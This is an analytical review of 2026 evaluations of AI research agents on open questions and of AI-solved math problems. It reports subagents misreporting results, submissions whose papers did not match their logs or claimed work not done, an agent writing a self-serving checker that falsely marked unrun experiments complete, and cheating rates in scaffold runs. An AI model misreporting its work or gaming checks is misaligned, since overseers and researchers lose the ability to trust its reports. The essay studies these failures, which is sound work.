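The agents started with attractive claims but gave them up when the data contradicted them. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, though seven of eleven collaborators had expected cherry-picking. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before it reached the final paper.

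Giving up early can also be a good policy when few directions lead to a result. But both shadow questions came from finished papers, so the method cannot show whether an agent would stop at the right time on a question that yields no result.

### Failure to backtrack

Backtracking means dropping a failing approach and returning to an earlier choice. The agents did this on a small scale by rerunning experiments and adding checks. The Personas agent tested a rival method with the same training budget and overturned its own main claim. Neither agent restarted the project with a different approach.

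In fifteen rounds of review, the subagent that acted as a referee never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, including the hand-picked data. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One external AI tool recommended acceptance of early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

The scaffold allowed a fresh start, since an agent could have given the question to a new subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts. Both agents had enough model credit to do this and finished with more than half of it unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

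*OpenFrontiers* (2026) offers more evidence that agents stop too soon. It includes both open problems and problems that people have already solved. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT models ended most attempts within minutes, although they had three hours. When the researchers made them continue, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 7 problems instead of 2, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 4 instead of 0. The agents' weak results are therefore partly due to how people run them. But extra time alone often didn't help, because most of Sonnet 5.5's longer attempts stalled and repeatedly reported no progress.

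Shi and colleagues have tried to measure this kind of behaviour without a reference solution. Their Open-Endedness Bench converts an agent's log into a graph that links each idea to the experiments that tested it. A language model extracts the ideas and must quote the log, and a program discards any quotation it can't find there. Only an executed experiment can support or refute an idea, so an agent gets no credit for describing good research it did not do.

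Most scores are the number of opportunities the agent took divided by the number it had. For revision, an opportunity arises whenever evidence contradicts one of the agent's ideas. The agent takes it by repairing the idea and running a successful test, or by stating a cause for the failure. Writing that something "did not work" does not count. If there are too few opportunities, the measure gives no score.

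On a benchmark in which agents train small language models, GPT-5.6 scored 0.43 for revision and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, scored 0.67. Such averages are rough because some agents' logs omit most of their reasoning. Shi and colleagues also found that, on nine of ten tasks from several benchmarks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. This fits the view that agents do better if they keep exploring, although a run that is going well may also leave more time for new ideas.

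Kirgis and colleagues reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether the shadow results were specific to one model or scaffold. A loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped before its budget ran out. The agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went to trying different hypotheses, and the agent began to scale up one of them only when little remained. Its use of real data with distribution shift was an improvement, but it also ended with a negative finding and no new method.

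The researchers conclude that the rerun reproduced nearly all the failures. That is fair for the final result, but the models reached it differently. Opus 4.8 settled on a conclusion too soon and left its money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol explored for too long and ran out of money. Both divided their effort badly between finding an idea and testing it properly.

### Limits of the shadow evaluations

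Two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues made only five runs, including two pilots in which Opus 4.8 ran without extended reasoning. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach to the question, and co-wrote the study that reported the grades. Lee and colleagues note that, unlike in their own method, the reviewers judged the papers without setting criteria beforehand.

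Some members of the core team are known for thinking that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence soon, and they accept that this view could have affected the design or the interpretation. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who led the project, describe the findings as tentative in their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* and invite people who disagree to join later evaluations. The team has also released its reviews and most of its logs so that others can check how it interpreted them.

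A reader objected in a comment on the essay that the test measures a model together with its scaffold. Many of the failures, such as poor budgeting and stopping at the wrong time, could come from the model or the scaffold. Two-thirds of the collaborators had also said that the scaffold might explain a failed run. The OpenClaw fault forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The rerun in Codex weakens this objection, but it covered only one question.

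The human authors also spent far longer on their papers and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused, and that the reviewers criticized the choice of experiments, not their number. This is a good answer for Opus 4.8 but a weaker one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money before it could test its chosen method on a large scale.

Bias probably can't explain the low grades, because AI reviewers with no stake in the outcome rejected the papers too. Those reviewers might reject any paper, though, and the study had no good paper to test them on. The results may also be out of date. On Into the Unknown, Opus 4.8 met 60% of the requirements for the research itself, and Opus 5.5, a later model in the same series, met 80%.

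### Follow-up papers for working scientists

Lee and colleagues obtained 15 unpublished research directions from ten scientists. In one, the agent has to find a better way to choose measurements in automated experiments. In another, it has to determine where a standard theory of plasma stops matching detailed simulations. Each task document sets out the direction, the choices left to the agent, the conditions for success and the files it must submit. Claude Opus 5 drafted the documents and the grading rubrics from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits.

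Agents had no time limit and could use the internet. They had eight graphics processors for directions that needed them. If an agent stopped without judging its submission complete, the researchers restarted it and told it to check its own work, up to five times.

A submission consists of a paper, the code and the logs, and it has to meet three conditions:

- Integrity: the work is honest, and every number in the paper matches the logs.
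- Completeness: the agent has supplied everything that the task required.
- Sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's conditions for success.

A rubric breaks each condition into narrow items, which Lee and colleagues call nodes. GPT-6 Astra judges every submission four times, and a submission passes an item if at least three of the four verdicts are favourable. A submission is valid only if it passes every item under all three conditions.

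None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid. Results for six of the agents show that the share of items passed is much more informative.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Completeness and sufficiency items passed | Submissions that passed every integrity item | Submissions that passed at least 90% of sufficiency items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
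| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 of them the paper did not match its code, and in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence. The judge also found 68 papers that claimed work the agent had not completed. Only one submission was complete, because 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the evaluation or a separate log for each training run. The agent missed the scientific targets in 83 cases.

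*Beyond fabrication* gives a milder explanation of the integrity figure than widespread fabrication. In its re-analysis, the judge's verdicts almost never recorded a failure on items designed to catch outright cheating, such as typing in a result by hand. The paper also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run. These errors would still mislead someone relying on the paper, but the remedy is better record-keeping more than a search for invented data.

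The number of failures also depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 submissions, a second judge from another company passed twice as many on integrity as the main judge. GPT-6 Astra was both the main judge and the highest-scoring agent, so favouritism is a concern. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order, but the sample was too small to rule this out. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which contains 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, addresses this risk by having four models review each solution independently.

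Lee and colleagues then read the logs of 64 runs to find out why the agents fell short. In 34 of them the agent backtracked too little, meaning that it recognised it had not met a requirement but wrote about the shortfall instead of trying another approach. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, developed a method that beat the older one on part of the data but did worse on the full dataset. After substantial attempts to improve the method, it admitted that the method also did worse on all three new materials and went on to write the paper.

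Even more often, in 58 of the 64 runs, agents checked their own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of a mathematical function at two settings, but its program ran them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that copied its list of experiments from that program instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four from the plan had never run. Later reviews relied on the same checker, so restarting the agent didn't help.

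Lee and colleagues also found no meaningful link between running time and the share of items passed when they compared submissions from a single agent. DeepSeek's agent typically ran for more than 19 hours and still scored near the bottom. Extra time seems to help only if the agent can recognise what is wrong with its own work.

### The same model on problems with an expert solution

REE has 100 problems, each with an expert solution to beat. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert on 86% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, mostly by adapting known methods. On Into the Unknown, none of Opus 5.5's 15 submissions was valid. The two benchmarks have very little in common, so the difference between 86% and zero does not show how much a known answer helps.

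| | REE | Into the Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | An expert solution to every problem | None, because nobody has pursued the directions |
| Measure | A number to improve | Written conditions, and about half of the directions have no single number to improve |
| Starting point | A working starter solution | Code and data from the original paper |
| Success | A better score than the expert's | Every item under three conditions, including the required files |

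The all-or-nothing rule for success can explain the zero on its own. An agent with an 86% chance of passing each of 20 independent requirements would pass all 20 only 5% of the time. At 80%, Opus 5.5's average on the items about the research direction, it would pass all 20 about 1% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, so the true chance would be higher, but the rule can still hide a good deal of partial success. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the sufficiency items, Opus 5.5's success rate on that condition rose from zero to 20%.

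All 15 of Opus 5.5's submissions lacked at least one required file, so it would have scored zero even if every scientific result had been excellent. Some of these files are important to good research. For example, a plan written before the evaluation makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. But omitting a file is a different failure from being unable to answer the research question.

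The closest comparison is whether the agent reached the scientific targets, regardless of missing files. The judge recorded missed targets in 9 of Opus 5.5's 15 submissions, so at most 6 (40%) reached them all, which is still far below 86%. Fifteen tasks are too few for a precise figure, and some of the targets may be impossible, but the scoring rule and the missing files do not explain the whole gap.

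A numerical measure and a working starter solution probably explain much of the rest. They let an agent hill-climb, making many small changes and keeping those that raise the score. An agent told to map where a theory breaks down has to decide which experiments would settle the question, and it has no score to measure its progress. The shadow evaluations suggest that agents can fail at this even when a human answer exists.

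Two other benchmarks help to separate these explanations. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) contains 56 tasks that physicists made from their own research. To pass a task, an agent must meet every automatic test and every essential item in an expert's rubric. The best of 26 combinations of model and settings passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. This suggests a strict pass rule keeps scores low even on work that a human expert has already done, although the physics tasks may be harder than REE's.

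InnovationEval tests whether an agent can match a human invention that the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a recent training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents did poorly even though a known answer exists and the gain is measurable. REE's high scores may therefore depend on problems that known methods can solve, while an open question may need a new method.

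None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the known answer. A better experiment would combine the two ways of grading. Scientists could write conditions for several directions they had finished but not published and for similar untried ones, without telling the agent or the judge which were which. If agents met fewer conditions on the untried directions, the known answer would be a much more likely explanation. Grading the scientists' finished work could also show whether a human paper would meet every condition, which Lee and colleagues could not test.

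### Choosing the measure and crediting null results

FrontierML, from the startup Synthetic Sciences, leaves out the measure of progress that a normal benchmark supplies. An agent has 12 hours and a virtual laboratory with graphics processors to work on one of 25 open problems in machine learning. It has to find its own way to tell whether its work is improving and decide how far to trust the result. The evaluators score its final method or model on a test it has not seen.

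In Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), none of five models reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average normalised score, 0.523, ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The problems include training language models without backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust a model's weights. Such problems are difficult whichever measure an agent uses, so the scores don't show how much worse the agents did because they had to choose their own. Synthetic Sciences could find out by rerunning the problems and giving the agents access to the hidden test.

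*TruthInsightBench* (2026) has 40 tasks drawn from published studies in ten scientific fields, but gives the agent only a neutral goal and the data. A language model judges how well the evidence supports the agent's claims, instead of comparing them with the published conclusion. A null result can score as high as a positive one if the evidence is equally good.

This helps address both errors that agents make. An agent should lose marks for reporting a chance pattern without checking it, or for dismissing a good idea after one weak test. Four scaffolds running the same model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They earned nearly 80% of the marks for evidence that others could inspect, but only about 13% for control tests and almost none for confirming a result on other data. These results come from one model and may not apply to stronger ones.

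The designers admitted a study only after recovering at least two of its main results from the data that the agent would receive. The benchmark therefore has no null cases, although its scoring accepts null results.

The tests with expert graders have the same gap. The shadow questions had led to papers, and the scientists in Into the Unknown chose directions they thought publishable. Some of those directions may turn out to be dead ends, but nobody knows which. Lee and colleagues say they object to agents abandoning an objective, not to negative findings as such. But abandoning the objective is the right decision on a real dead end, and their rubric would still record the missed target as a failure.

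Shadow evaluations could fill this gap if researchers contributed projects they had abandoned after thorough tests. These researchers would know which approaches had failed and how much evidence it took to convince them, so they could judge whether an agent had stopped for good reasons. Mixing abandoned projects with successful ones would show whether the agent could tell them apart.

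## Open problems solved by AI in mathematics and computer science

Agents did badly on open experimental questions in 2026, but in mathematics and theoretical computer science AI systems solved problems that had been open for decades. These results are the strongest evidence against a wide gap between AI performance on solved problems and on open ones. The companies behind them have published very little about how often their systems failed.

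### Three results from autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, so the hypothesis would limit how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude failed but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

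Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, then worked with Claude on a full proof from 6 October to 16 November. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. An older proof of a similar statement, about curves over finite number systems, used polynomials that vanish to a high order. This method has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, and Claude's idea was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, which transfer functions between groups of symmetries.

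Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Volunteers compiled it and ran several independent checkers, and the Lean community declared "full confidence" in it the next day. Nobody can yet explain the whole proof. Alpöge has not mastered large parts of it, and a prose version drafted with Claude exceeded 250,000 pages.

The second problem was how fast a computer can multiply two n × n matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and others had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. It can't go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true value. On 2 October OpenAI released a proof by one of its models that the exponent can be lowered to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it released another proof, also by a model, that no method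 can go lower, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the November proof works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, someone could use it repeatedly to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually become smaller than a minimum size that the model had proved separately. People's main contribution came after the October proof, when outside mathematicians reworked it.

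The third result overturned two assumptions about how fast 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths can be solved. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively, and decades of work had not lowered either exponent. Researchers came to assume that neither could be lowered, and used this to argue that many other problems were hard as well.

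Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided*, lower the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). For a list of a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent alone would save less than 2% of the steps, and the method has enormous fixed overhead. But the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses ruled out any fixed reduction in these exponents, so both hypotheses are false.

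An internal Anthropic model found the method after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related assumption. The model broke the assumption instead, writing 16 million tokens without any human input. Its method multiplies long, thin matrices when only some entries of the product are needed, and skips calculations that serve only the other entries.

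Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the algorithm, extended it, and connected it to 3SUM and shortest paths mainly through existing results. Researchers had proved those results to show that some problems are at least as hard as others, but the results also show how to turn a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another.

Unlike benchmark tasks built from published successes, these problems came with no guarantee that the result sought was achievable. Mathematicians at least expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, and thousands of published results assume it. For 3SUM, most experts believed that no faster method existed, which turned out to be false. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a text from about two years earlier in which the computer scientist Bill Gasarch explained the reasons for this belief. One was that many people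 had looked for a faster method and failed, which Gasarch admitted is not mathematical evidence.

The Anthropic model found its method despite that consensus, while working on a different question. An AI system can therefore solve an open problem without any assurance that an answer exists. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of this because an expert guided the work for six weeks.

### FrontierMath and its open problems

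Epoch AI runs two mathematics tests, one with known answers and one made of open problems. The first is the original FrontierMath, and the mathematicians who wrote its problems know the answers. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. He had predicted that models would solve 32% of the original FrontierMath problems by the end of the year, but they had solved 94% by September.

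FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that "professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve". In its launch announcement, Epoch AI noted that AI systems had already solved several open Erdős problems, but that nobody knew how hard people had tried to solve them.

The first problem in the set to be solved concerns hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it with a construction that, together with a limit two mathematicians had already proved, establishes how a certain quantity grows as the hypergraphs get larger. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a computer-checked version of the construction, names Kevin Barreto and Liam Price as the people who prompted the model.

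OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 Sol by July, so this solution probably came at least two months before models reached 94% on the known-answer set. The most famous results came after that score, in October and November. On this rough chronology, scores on solved problems and results on open ones improved over the same period, and the lesser-known open problems were solved first. There seems to be no published count of how many other problems in Epoch AI's open set have been solved since, so we can't compare the two rates month by month.

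The Erdős problems allow a comparison of rates, and the gap looks huge. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, or about 3%, which is low for a benchmark. But the set includes only problems that were still unsolved when Adamczewski and Bloom compiled it. That excluded the easy ones people had tried, and it means mathematicians' own success rate on the 68 was zero at the time.

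A fairer comparison would use the same problems for both tasks, as one earlier experiment nearly did. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better solutions by repeatedly modifying programs. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8.

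AlphaEvolve at least matched the best known result, which is the known-answer part of the task, on 59 of the 67 problems (88%). It beat that result, which is the open part, on 23 (34%). The gap in ability is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the 36 results it only matched may already be the best possible. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought that an expert could have obtained any one of the improvements with a few months of work.

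### How many problems the systems tried

A list of solved problems is a selection of successes, like the published papers that benchmark designers draw on. The table shows the attempts with a published count of problems tried, plus two without one.

| Attempt | Problems tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 67 | 23 improved, 36 matched |
| OpenAI on First Proof, February 2026 | 10, with unpublished answers | At least 5 probably correct |
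| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 solved |
| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | Not published | 10 solved |
| OpenAI's manuscripts, October 2026 | Not published | 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems |

OpenAI at first believed that its model's attempt at another First Proof problem was also correct, but later accepted that it was wrong. A model's developers can therefore misjudge a proof that nobody has formally checked.

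*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines the October release, whose 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families, each about one problem or a few closely related ones. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of families that OpenAI's models attempted. It would be 93% if they tried 400 and under 4% if they tried 10,000. Both are conceivable, because an attempt can be short. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that most of the October results came from a single prompt.

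OpenAI's earlier announcements also left out how many problems it had tested its models on. When one of its models disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture about points exactly one unit apart, the company said it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. It did not say how large the collection was.

OpenAI put the computing cost of the August results at around $2,000. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* objected that this figure leaves out unsuccessful attempts and the problems the model tried but did not solve. Adamczewski and Bloom's estimate of about $10,000 per solved Erdős problem includes the failures.

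Companies sometimes report failures. Anthropic described Claude's unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August, three months before the successful one. But that attempt had produced a publishable by-product, and Anthropic would have been less likely to report one that produced nothing.

The successes prove that AI systems can solve some open problems, including very hard ones. But the number of problems attempted is missing, so the successes can't be used to estimate the chance that a system will solve the next one, which a score on solved problems is supposed to predict.

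### Proofs that followed an announcement

The matrix multiplication result looks like a natural test of Wiener's view that knowing an answer exists is about half the work. Researchers took 55 years to lower the exponent from 2.81 to about 2.371. After OpenAI announced an exponent of 9/4 (2.25) on 2 October, outside researchers produced their own proofs within weeks.

OpenAI had shown that faster methods for multiplying matrices must exist, but had not constructed one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 27 October 2026) both give explicit methods. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends the result from complex numbers to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. It also proves that this kind of argument can't bring the exponent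 below 9/4. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 9 November 2026) gives another version that also works in all of these systems.

The four papers do not show how much it helps just to know that an answer exists, because OpenAI published its proof along with the exponent and all four build on that proof. The proof starts from identities for multiplying polynomials.

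The same thing happened even faster with the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about how long a computer needs to decide whether a logical formula can be true. OpenAI's refutation is dated 25 October and, as before, everyone could read it. By 28 October, Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

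To isolate the effect of knowing that a result is true, somebody would have to announce a true result and keep the method secret. The Riemann proof comes a little closer to this, because its ideas are hard to extract from 17 million lines of uncommented code. But Alpöge names the main idea in a four-page note, so anyone else who wrote a short proof would still have had a hint.

The 3SUM result led to a small experiment on the value of the direction. Vassilevska Williams had long believed that a 2019 conjecture about a related matrix problem was false. She and a doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, had tried to refute it with essentially the approach that Claude later used, but they started from different algebraic identities and the attempt failed. Akmal's notes had been untouched since March 2023.

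After seeing Claude's proof, Vassilevska Williams gave two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, the notes, the 2019 paper and a 1982 paper containing an identity that does work. She told them to refute the conjecture without using the internet. Fable 5.1 did so in 20 minutes and Opus 5.5 in 27. With two more prompts, both also refuted the 3SUM and shortest paths assumptions, but they doubted the result because it seemed so implausible.

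Without the notes, neither model refuted the conjecture in three attempts. In one attempt, Fable 5.1 wrote that it did not think a refutation existed along that route. The prompts in both conditions told the models to refute the conjecture, so they had the same reason to believe that a refutation existed. They also had the paper with the right identity. But they lacked the approach, and knowing that an answer existed did not make up for that.

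The sample is very small, with only one run per model in the first condition. An expert who already knew the solution also chose the materials. The internal model found the approach without the notes too, so a stronger model or a longer search can make the hint unnecessary. The notes are a good example of an idea dropped before it was clearly tested. They contained most of a solution to a famous problem, but nobody outside the group could have known this.

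### Why mathematics may transfer better than experiments

In mathematics, success on solved problems should be a better guide to success on open ones, mainly because a computer can check a formal proof, which brings the false-positive rate f close to zero. An agent that misreads a noisy training run gets no such correction, which helps explain the failures on experimental questions.

The protection covers only what Lean has checked. Xie looked at 38 prominent families in OpenAI's release, and 19 of them were labeled as having a formal proof of their main result. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no formal proofs after a sign error was found.

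A formal proof may also differ from the written one that accompanies it. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found such a mismatch in OpenAI's announced result on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Readers of the written proof can't rely on the computer's check, though the mismatch does not make the formal theorem false.

Checking proofs has become faster even without Lean. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it went online, Vakil reported that several people using AI models had found problems in it.

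A disproof also counts as a result, unlike most failures of a new training method. Six of Xie's 38 families are counterexamples to a conjecture, or show that one fails in a particular case. The refutations of the 3SUM, shortest paths and exponential-time assumptions are also disproofs. The base rate p is therefore close to 1, as it is on a benchmark, although many of the answers may be too hard to find.

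Failed attempts in mathematics are also cheap. The 16 million tokens behind the 3SUM result would cost $400 at an assumed price of $25 per million. A developer can run thousands of such attempts at once and let a program discard the failures. A machine learning experiment needs graphics processors and takes hours or days, and a negative result may mean only that the experiment was too small.

Most of the material a mathematician needs is also text that is already in a model's training data. Xie found that many of the proofs applied established methods in new settings. The expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly said that machines generally solve well-defined problems whose proofs share elements with known ones. This leaves some doubt about whether AI can solve problems that need new concepts, although Claude's part in the Riemann proof partly answers it.

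Mathematics has a large stock of questions that people have already stated precisely and judged important, so a system rarely has to choose one. When nobody has pointed to the question, a result can go unnoticed. In OpenAI's November proof about matrix multiplication, the model also proved, on the way to the main result, a new minimum size for circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. Every earlier minimum of this kind had grown only in proportion to the length of the list, and improving on that had been an open problem since the 1970s. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI noticed, and two outside mathematicians spotted the result when they read the published proof.

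## Whether success on solved tasks predicts success on open ones

The case for using solved tasks as a forecast rests on three claims:

- Agents need largely the same skills for solved and open questions.
- Models that do better on solved tasks also do better on open ones.
- Much frontier AI research is hill-climbing on a fixed measure, as many benchmark tasks are.

Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them is of uneven quality.

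### Shared skills

ReplicationBench, a 2025 test in which agents reproduce results from astrophysics papers, justifies testing replication by its overlap in skills with work on open problems. Both require writing code, running it and reading the output.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers good evidence that some of these skills are general. Its system, AIDE², rewrites the scaffold of a research agent without changing the model inside it, tests each new version on machine learning and programming tasks, and keeps the versions that score better. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. A scaffold that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

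The researchers then tested the final version on four benchmarks they had not used for selection. It matched or beat the engineers' scaffold on all four, one of which involved improving a weather forecasting model, a subject absent from the selection tasks. Cheating also fell from 55% of runs to 32% on a separate set of tasks.

However, all these tasks had a score for the agent to improve, so the experiment shows that skill transfers between subjects, but not that it transfers to questions without a score.

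Epoch AI's taxonomy divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. PaperBench tests building and running thoroughly and analysis in part, but its designers decide what to work on before the agent starts.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses the same taxonomy to classify the output of coding agents used by the company's researchers. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. The small share is only weak evidence that agents plan badly. A decision to cancel a project takes one sentence and a training program takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, so its agents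 rarely get to do this planning.

Suppose an agent answers an open question only if it picks a workable approach, implements it correctly and interprets the results correctly, and its chances of doing each are 20%, 50% and 50%. It then succeeds 5% of the time. If its implementation becomes perfect, its score on a benchmark that tests only implementation rises from 50% to 100%, and its success rate on open questions doubles to 10%. Implementation can't improve after that, so a benchmark of solved tasks may predict progress on open questions for years and then stop doing so. OpenAI expects something similar in its own work, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

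Researchers could test this directly by giving the original and final versions of Srikanth and colleagues' agents the research directions from Into the Unknown, the benchmark of unpublished follow-ups to scientists' own papers. If the final version met more of the scientists' conditions, its skills would carry over to questions without a score. If it improved only on scored tasks, the skills needed for solved and open tasks would overlap much less than the designers of replication tests hope.

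### Choosing what to try

Several tests from 2026 measure how well AI systems make research choices. They reach very different results, partly because they have different answer keys.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, and the first model decides what to try next. In a sample task, the model selects 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The goal is for a small language model trained on that selection to predict new text as well as possible. The test itself has eight tasks, each limited to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

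Jaffe and Sherburn used the results of human experts as the answer key. They recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each task, and kept the best attempt. They then compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. A model that takes 10 hours to reach a score that took the expert 20 has a multiplier of 2. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, and Opus 5.5 had 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

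This is an impressive result, but the multiplier measures how fast a model reaches a score that another run has already reached. If a model overtakes the expert, the size of its lead doesn't affect the multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and converting the result, but Opus 5's score has also been reached before. They separately report the model's final score relative to the expert's, which does reward going further. This measure has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The multiplier has grown faster, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, since doubling a score may be harder than halving the time needed to reach one.

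The tasks also exclude dead ends, because each one had to allow an expert to do far better than a naive solution within the 40 hours.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests an earlier decision, which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, all on AI safety. Experienced researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time before the discussion, and 68% of the time afterwards when they felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the answer key on these pairs 77% of the time.

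The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answer key on 60% of the pairs, against 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), a November rerun, reported two newer models near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably, and a score slightly under 50% may be due to chance.

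Nobody carried out the proposals, so the answer key shows which ones researchers preferred, not which would have worked. It also includes only the pairs people could most easily agree on. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on this test but matched the best experts at choosing experiments on four of TasteVal's tasks. It may judge proposals badly, or researchers' preferences may be a poor guide to which proposals would succeed.

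*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI research proposals with the papers that people in the same field went on to write. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas, agents fell well short of the human researchers' choices, though they came closer in broad directions than in concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing which were AI-written found the largest gap in expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests the agents had not found good directions that people had overlooked. But an answer key made of published papers leaves out the ideas that people tried and dropped, so it can't show whether an agent would have avoided them.

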